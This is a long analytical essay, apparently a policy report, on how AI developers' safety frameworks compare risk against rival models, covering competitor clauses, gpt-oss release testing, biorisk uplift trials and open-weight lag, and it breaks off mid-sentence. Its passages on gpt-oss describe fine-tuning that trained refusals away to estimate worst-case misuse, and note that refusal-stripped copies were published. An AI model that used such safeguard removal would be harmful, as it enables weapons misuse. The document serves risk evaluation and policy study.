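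Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters on answers, controls on trusted users' access and continual testing for ways around the safeguards. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, the recommended security would have to withstand the strongest attackers not bound by an industry-wide safety regime, and Anthropic says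 it cannot commit to such recommendations alone.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others pressed ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had promised acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That overstates the contrast, since the previous policy had contained a competitor clause since October 2024. The old text required the safeguards by default but let Anthropic reduce them if a rival's conduct gave it a reason to, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to meet the full industry standard only when its rivals' position or conduct satisfies certain conditions.

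The argument about pausing is a version of the claim that a careful developer makes the world safer by taking part. That claim holds only while the developer stays more careful than its rivals, so the argument depends heavily on Anthropic's unconditional plans.

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons plausibly connected with automation.

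If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction and to delay until it can. Finally, if a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

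These commitments raise a company's safeguards when rivals behave well, whereas the older clause lowered them when rivals behaved badly. They could give companies some of the assurance they would need in Krueger's stag hunt. Anthropic hopes that such promises, together with clear evidence of other developers' safety work, will help prevent an inadvertent race to the bottom. However, two companies with identical promises could keep them at either a high or a low level of safety, because each would have to match a careful rival but neither would have to go first.

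Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when several companies approach the threshold together and just one competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation most likely to cause drift. Anthropic would not have a clear lead, so the first promise would not apply, and it could not say that all its competitors have strong safeguards, so the promise to match them would not apply either. Even without such a competitor, the promise that depends on a lead may seldom apply. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

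The burden of proof has also moved. OpenAI's clause requires evidence about a rival before the company may relax its safeguards, so uncertainty is a reason to keep them. Under Appendix A, Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence about rivals, which can leave it free to continue when it is unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Version 3.1 states explicitly that Anthropic is free to do this, which the company says was also true under version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026).

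Anthropic's version 3.4 does more than the other five companies' clauses to keep attention on absolute risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it determines that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements would make a decision to accept more risk easier to see, but they do not limit how much risk the company can accept, and they depend on Anthropic's own judgement that the total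 risk is high.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Appendix A became relevant in practice in November 2026. The newsletter writer Nicholas Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. According to a document published with its newest model the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was somewhat uncertain.

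It is unclear whether this finding about Anthropic's expected rate of progress activates the commitments. Appendix A applies to models that Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop, and a model counts as highly capable when Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. The finding does not identify such a model or when one will arrive. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Even if an expected model qualifies, the duty to delay would also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

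The episode shows how hard these judgements are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive confidential data when it examined Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. A competitor with only public test results would find it even harder to "rigorously confirm" anything similar.

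### Whether companies have used these clauses

It is unclear whether any company has invoked a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues described the clauses in October 2025 but mentioned no case of a company using one. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation its new policy was meant to prepare for, in which careful developers lose ground to careless ones, "has not yet arisen". That suggests Anthropic had not seen a need for its old clause, but it isn't evidence about other companies.

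OpenAI promises public acknowledgement and Anthropic has reporting rules, so there should be a record if either company openly uses its provisions. Companies may have a reason to avoid creating that record. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer which recognises a danger, installs safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. It might have less difficulty if it had found from the start that its model added too little risk to reach a threshold.

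Under the Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks, a company can compare its model with other models and conclude that it does not reach the relevant level. This reduces the safeguards the model needs without anyone invoking a clause. To detect this, an outsider would need to know which models the assessors used for comparison and what they would have concluded if those models had not existed.

Developers can also act more cautiously than their written policies suggest. Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to strengthen its safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial given how close the leading American companies are to one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), the essay announcing the delay, argues that the size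 of AI's risks depends on what developers and societies choose to do. A company can evidently accept a competitive disadvantage while its rivals continue, but a voluntary delay gives those rivals little assurance about the next model. Anthropic can also revise its written policy. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, though it described several of the changes as clarifications.

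## Release decisions justified by what was already available

The argument that a capability is already within public reach is older than any safety framework. OpenAI faced this argument in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

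Outsiders were rebuilding GPT-2 while OpenAI released it in stages. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, said in June that he had reproduced the model but decided not to release his copy. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released a version of about the full size, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had already listed the likelihood and timing of replication among the factors in its May release. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original schedule as a test of staged release and had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The replications limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting, but there is little sign that they determined the release date.

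Five years later, the United States government considered whether to restrict open weights. In its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The agency compared open models with closed ones and with other existing technologies, so that open models would not face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. A developer that uses marginal risk to justify a release comes closer to the reasoning NTIA warned against than the agency did in using it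 to test a proposed government restriction.

### The two tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses the absolute question of whether attackers could modify the larger model until it reached High, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards. It also addresses the marginal question of whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

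In biology, the High threshold in OpenAI's framework refers to the extra help a model gives to novices, so it is not strictly a measure of absolute risk. But the framework measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so other companies' later releases do not make the threshold harder to reach.

The released version refuses dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so OpenAI could not answer either question by testing that version alone. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build an equivalent model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they rewarded one version for complying with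 unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They trained another on biology tasks with a web browser, and a third on hacking exercises.

Their closed comparison was o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most a skilled user might get from it. Their open comparisons were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also included a Perplexity research tool to stand in for a DeepSeek model with web access.

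The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of practical know-how and below it on the other three internal tests. It also did worse than expert biologists at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average. In cybersecurity, every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Extra training on hacking made little difference, apparently because most failures came from general problems such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review committee, concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either area.

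That conclusion depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. The threshold was also close given the industry's pace, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology only weeks earlier.

### How much gpt-oss added to existing open models

The results on the marginal question varied more from test to test.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open models |
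|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how (multiple choice) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Faults in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |

Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, but judged that it would not substantially advance what open models could do. The result in the last row of the table fits that judgement least well. Scientists wrote that test's questions from procedures they had used themselves that are not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. If most would-be attackers fail at hands-on troubleshooting, a clear lead on this test matters more than near-ties on the others. Still, every model scored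 below 36.4%, the score needed to rank in the top fifth of the experts who took the test.

A rolling baseline can change the result of a marginal risk comparison within a single assessment, as happened while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss on tests relevant to biosecurity, so the measured increment shrank. The change probably did not decide the outcome, since gpt-oss had passed the absolute test and its average lead over R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests was only three to five points.

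OpenAI assessed marginal risk only for biology. For cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study does not measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking abilities of open models. The o3 comparison is also less useful for assessing marginal risk than for the absolute test, because OpenAI can cut off an attacker who uses o3.

Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open models as they had modified gpt-oss. They pointed out that this underestimates what the rivals could do in the worst case, which would make the true increment from gpt-oss smaller than it looked. The comparison also does not measure how dangerous the baseline was. If a modified Kimi K2 was much more capable than the tests showed, gpt-oss added less risk, but the existing risk was higher than OpenAI's comparison suggested.

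METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It rejected a recommendation to stop using the test on published protocols when deciding whether a model is High. The reviewers objected that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. Since gpt-oss scored below the experts on that test, keeping it also supported the finding that the model was below High. OpenAI also rejected a proposal to measure how much open models could help where closed models refuse to answer. This would have been relevant to marginal risk, but OpenAI expected to learn little because closed models already answered most of the harmless substitute questions in its tests.

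Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could gradually raise capabilities to High or Critical levels without any single clear jump. They wrote that developers should therefore consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Whether OpenAI used a moving target

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, objected that OpenAI's approach was based on a "moving target", tied to internal rules and without outside oversight.

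Their description fits the marginal test well, since two of the three open models in the comparison appeared during the assessment. It fits the absolute test less well, because a release by Alibaba or Moonshot could not change OpenAI's definition of High, though OpenAI itself could. The outside reviewers influenced the method but had no power to stop the release.

What other developers did next strengthens the objection. Özcan and colleagues report that, within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. People also published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed. However carefully OpenAI measured its own increment, it had no influence over the standard the next developer applied.

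### Reasons given for the releases of 2026

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. On 15 October it released a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two Apple desktop computers. That weakens the assumption that only well-equipped attackers could use a model of this size, although running one for many users still takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

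According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta said it gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights. It also said the model met release criteria based on its scaling framework. It is unclear whether those criteria include a comparison with rival models. Meta's February 2025 framework included one in its test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under arrangements announced in August, Meta's independent directors can approve the criteria and review whether each release meets them.

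Meta's assessments of its closed models cannot simply carry over to open weights. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares the hosted model with both the company's risk thresholds and other models of similar capability. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates a version with stronger reasoning as moderate or lower risk "when deployed within Meta AI". That rating relies partly on existing protections, which people could remove from a downloaded copy.

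Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day as Muse Glimmer. He wrote that wide access to AI lets people and institutions check one another, and that defenders will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. On biological and chemical weapons, he wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. This argument uses the world before modern AI as its baseline, so it does not depend on how capable earlier open models were.

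Mark Zuckerberg's older position was closer to a pre-AI baseline. In an earlier essay quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, he proposed starting with whether a model could facilitate more harm than information quickly found through Google or other search results. This comparison excludes modern AI only if the search results contain no AI-written answers.

Meta treats other companies' releases mainly as competition. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented Meta's commitment to openness as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. In Meta's essay, he also urged great care about restricting capabilities, "especially if other nations pursue less restrictive paths". One open release can therefore encourage another even if no one claims that the second adds little risk.

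It is unclear what risk comparison, if any, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Xiaomi made before their open-weight releases of 2026. They may have tested their models and judged them safe. Özcan and colleagues allowed that DeepSeek and Alibaba might have done so in 2025. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer used a rolling baseline, a fixed one or none.

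Direct evidence of a chain would be one developer defending its release by pointing to an earlier open model, and another developer then defending its own release by pointing to the first developer's. OpenAI provided one link when it cited Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 in defense of gpt-oss. No second link, such as a 2026 release defended by comparison with gpt-oss, is known yet.

A company can raise the baseline for others without making a marginal risk argument itself. OpenAI included Kimi K2 in its comparison because people could download it, whatever Moonshot's reasons for releasing it. Even a complete record of published justifications would therefore miss some of the releases that raise the baseline.

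### Keeping open models behind the frontier

OpenAI and Meta have released open weights while keeping newer models closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which followed two days later. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported in August that Meta would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 as a closed model before Muse Spark Open appeared. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would open 1.3 too.

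There is a sensible reason for the practice. By the time a developer releases a model's weights, it may have spent months watching people use a stronger model through its own service, where it can intervene. Defenders have also had time to prepare. But the frontier is a moving baseline, so a model can fall further behind it without becoming any less dangerous, as gpt-oss did when OpenAI released GPT-5.

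AI Frontiers' commentary objects instead that the practice is too cautious. If the best models are always closed, businesses, researchers and public agencies depend on a few companies for technology they cannot inspect, adapt or run privately. The commentary proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. It would require evidence of that risk to reach a minimum level of confidence. It also points out that a model's safeguards are only one line of defence, since banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

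Dependence has real drawbacks that a calculation of added risk leaves out. The commentary's claim that even the best models then gave attackers only negligible advantages is weaker. When it appeared at the end of August 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. Requiring confident evidence of harm also favours small steps, because a trial that could detect a large jump in risk may be unable to distinguish a small one from chance.

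The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain independent tests before release and to document their decisions. If developers had to name the models used for comparison in those documents, outsiders could at least see when the baseline had moved.

### Decisions that leave no record

Developers released most of the models discussed so far, although OpenAI held GPT-2 back for some months. If a company tests a model, finds that releasing it openly would add too much risk and keeps it closed, it has little reason to publish the results. Suppose developers assess ten models and a marginal criterion stops four. The public sees six releases, each with a small reported increase in risk. It would see the same six reports if the criterion were lax enough to pass all ten and developers had dropped the other four for commercial reasons.

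Some decisions to keep a model closed leave public evidence. Meta delayed Llama Behemoth, which it had planned as its largest open model. According to AI Frontiers, the company later cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. This statement does not show how much weight safety had, or what baseline Meta would have used. If Meta never releases Muse Spark 1.3 openly, outsiders may again be unable to distinguish concern about misuse from a wish to charge for access.

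OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed of these records, but it may be unrepresentative, because a developer is more likely to publish a worst-case study when the worst case turns out to be tolerable.

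## Uplift trials and the choice of comparison group

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss mainly with test questions and exercises. These tests leave out the model's potential users, who may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a bad answer. Uplift trials include such people by comparing volunteers who have the model (the treatment group) with volunteers who do not (the control group). Researchers assign the volunteers at random, so the groups should be similar on average in skill and patience, and a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the model. Ideally, the graders do not know which volunteers had the model.

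The baseline in an uplift trial is whatever the control group is allowed to use. Internet access without AI tools gives a baseline close to pre-AI, while access to last year's model or any public AI gives a post-AI baseline. If researchers keep updating the list of permitted tools, the trials have a rolling baseline.

### One model, two results

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task without AI, 20% can do it with last year's model and 25% can do it with the new one. The new model's uplift is 2.5 times if the control group has no AI and 1.25 times if it has last year's model. A regulator deciding whether to allow the new model may reasonably care more about the 1.25 figure, since last year's model might stay available whatever the regulator decides. The regulator still needs the 2.5 figure to learn how much AI has raised the danger in total.

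The two comparisons also require very different numbers of people. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They often aim for 80% power, which means that a real difference of the expected size has an 80% chance of turning out significant. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each group then needs roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² people.

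| Comparison | Success rates | Uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model against no AI | 20% and 10% | 2 times | About 197 |
| New model against no AI | 25% and 10% | 2.5 times | About 97 |
| New model against last year's | 25% and 20% | 1.25 times | About 1,090 |

Most of the increase comes from the squared term. Cutting the difference from 15 points to 5 multiplies the number of people needed by nine. The rest comes from the control group's higher success rate, which makes its results more variable.

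A series of trials can miss a large overall change if each new model is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose the success rate is 10% with no AI, and three successive models each raise it by five percentage points, to 25%. Researchers compare the first model with no AI and each later model with the one before it, using 100 people per group. Each trial has between a 13% and a 19% chance of detecting the increase, and there is about a 60% chance that all three find no significant difference. Comparing the third model with no AI, with the same group sizes, would give about an 81% chance of detecting the full increase.

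### The trials of 2024

Two early studies compared people using a language model and the internet with people using the internet alone. The research organisation RAND reported that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of a biological attack. In its experiment, twelve teams of researchers acted as groups planning an attack. Eight had the internet and a language model, four had only the internet, and experts scored the written plans. On a nine-point scale, teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with another model scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

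With only four control teams, differences in skill could easily have hidden a moderate effect. RAND added an extra team because some of the others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Its members had a lot of experience with language models, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model.

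OpenAI's larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4. It reports "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

Online summaries of the two studies were titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. Both titles overstate the results. RAND did not detect an effect with twelve teams, and OpenAI found a small, uncertain one.

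### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so the trial measured the models' capabilities rather than what the released products would allow. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the control group, 42% to the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to the group with Opus 4.

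Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and expected one of five times or more to create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times. This was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Other tests pointed the same way, and the company adopted them as "a precautionary and provisional action", in a statement quoted by Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

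A different control group could have made the result look much less worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already public, had an uplift of 1.53 times in an earlier round. Dividing 2.53 by 1.53 suggests that people with Opus 4 would have scored about 1.65 times as much as people with Sonnet 3.7. This estimate is rough because it combines separate rounds, but it is far below 2.8. A developer that switches to a control group using an older model therefore has to lower its thresholds too, or the same model will seem safer. Anthropic considered both comparisons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Opus 4 had performed significantly better than both Google search and earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

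Few developers seem to run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial for Anthropic and none for six other companies, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study in 2024.

### Trials that allow comparison with older models

Anthropic has also run a series of trials in which biologists with doctorates write a protocol for a difficult virology task. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for three models. The control scores below come from dividing each model group's score by its uplift.

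| Model | Score with the model | Implied control score | Uplift | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

Between the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials, the score of people using the model rose by 34%, but the uplift, which is the ratio of their score to the control group's, rose by only 8% because the control group also improved. Anthropic attributes the higher control score to the time allowed, which increased from two days to four. If AI answers had leaked into the control group's searches, they would have affected the ratio in the same way.

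The control score also mattered to the verdict. Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift of more than two times would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 would have exceeded that threshold if the average score of the control group, which had only eleven members, had been about half a percentage point lower.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial that included a group with an older model. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the new Claude Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 group's protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures, and the Mythos Preview group's averaged 4.3. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but only as better "on average" than those of the Opus 4.6 group. We would expect this from the sample-size arithmetic, since the difference from an older model is usually smaller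 and harder to establish.

Even with a fixed control group, a developer can change the threshold. Anthropic's other warning threshold for Opus 4.5 was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met it, but by then Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8. Anthropic had described the original threshold as highly conservative and said it might change, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. That is a reasonable argument for a stricter threshold, but someone who read only the two verdicts would not know that Mythos Preview had met the one set for Opus 4.5.

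Anthropic has warned that judging models against their predecessors can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. It therefore declined to treat Opus 4.5's small lead over two earlier models on a set of creative biology questions as strong evidence that the model was below its next danger level. Yet it used a similar comparison in another Mythos Preview trial, where ten biologists tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. A result counted as notable only if it was credible, substantially improved by the model, and distinguishable from the results of earlier models. A dangerous plan could fail the last condition because an older model could have helped produce one like it. That condition did not decide the outcome, since graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

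### Answers on a screen and work in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 compared models from 2025 with the internet alone, but their results were far apart. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without technical backgrounds each did many tasks, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 could program and typically did one long task each. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered without AI.

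The second trial took place in a real laboratory. Anthropic had tried this on a small scale in 2024, with eight people and basic tasks. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no uplift, but says that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

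Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the skills needed to build a virus, using safe substitutes. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

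The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference far from significant. The models seemed to help more with partial progress. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance.

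Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of success. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned test.

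The main comparison had little chance of finding a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The control group's actual rate was much lower, and they calculated that this gave the trial only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take roughly 320 people per group.

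The trial gives good reason to doubt that high scores on written tests translate directly into laboratory success. The models often suggested incorrect materials and genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial does not support treating these models as harmless additions to a future baseline. If their true effect is 1.4 times, the control group in a later trial that allows them will have a success rate 40% higher than it would be without them, and the trial will measure only what the newer model adds.

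### Control groups that use AI anyway

A control group is contaminated when its members use the kind of help that the trial is supposed to withhold. In the invented example, suppose that 30% of the no-AI group secretly use the new model and succeed as often as the treatment group. The control group's success rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, and the measured uplift falls from 2.5 times to about 1.7 times. This smaller effect is harder to detect, so the trial needs about 222 people per group instead of 97.

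Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on participants' devices and the laboratory's network, and forbade participants to study the tasks at home. Even so, four of the 76 controls admitted to using AI occasionally, although excluding them changed no conclusion. Others may have used it without admitting it, and the temptation probably grew, because the controls became more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them.

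Zhang and colleagues relied more on instructions. They told the control group to avoid Google's AI summaries by using its "Web" tab, and they recorded use of the models on their own platform. They could not rule out model use elsewhere, but thought it unlikely because most people doing the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers.

Such precautions are necessary because ordinary search now includes AI answers. A trial that lets its control group use the internet normally has a post-AI baseline, even if the researchers still call the group "internet only". Two trials with "internet only" controls could therefore measure uplift against different baselines.

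Anthropic's reasons for its choice of control group now conflict. It wrote in 2025 that researchers should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. For many people today, that alternative is an AI summary or a free chatbot, so under the same principle the control group would now use AI. But Anthropic also says in its system cards that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which would exclude newer AI.

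Researchers cannot fully recreate the internet of 2023 by blocking chatbots. Control participants can still read web pages written with AI and use what they learned from chatbots before the trial, which makes the control group stronger. But people who have come to rely on AI may be worse at ordinary searching than people were in 2023, which would make the measured uplift too large.

Another approach is to ask experts how long the work would have taken without AI. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models and asked each pair to plan the protection of a crop against a hypothetical disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. The pairs finished in 16 hours. Participants cannot contaminate this estimate, but it depends on the graders' judgement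 because nobody did the work without AI. In a separate chemistry exercise, Anthropic used an internet-only control group and reported significant uplift.

### From volunteers to attackers

The volunteers in these trials differ from real attackers in ways that could make the measured uplift too high or too low. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and treated the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain materials, set up equipment and combine the steps, and a model's help with one task may matter little if the attacker still cannot do another. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, or use newer models with better tools. For such reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

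Skill in using AI adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. As people become more practised, the uplift from an old model may rise. A 2025 trial may therefore understate what the same model adds to the baseline in 2027.

Trials also measure averages, while the risk of a catastrophe may depend on a few unusually capable people. A model that enables one person in a hundred to succeed and does nothing for the rest would barely change a group's average score. A trial with 77 people in the treatment group could easily not include such a person.

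A trial also cannot show how many people will attempt an attack, because the researchers decide how many volunteers take part and what they work on. Outside the laboratory, more people might try an attack if a model makes it seem feasible. If the model doubled both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks would be four times as high, but even a perfect trial would measure only a twofold uplift.

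## Measurements of how quickly open-weight models catch up

Under a rolling baseline, a new ability joins the baseline once people can get it without a developer's restrictions. That usually happens when an open-weight model matches the closed model that had the ability first. The time between the two is the open-weight lag. To measure it, researchers choose a test and a score, then find when a closed model and an open model first reached that score:

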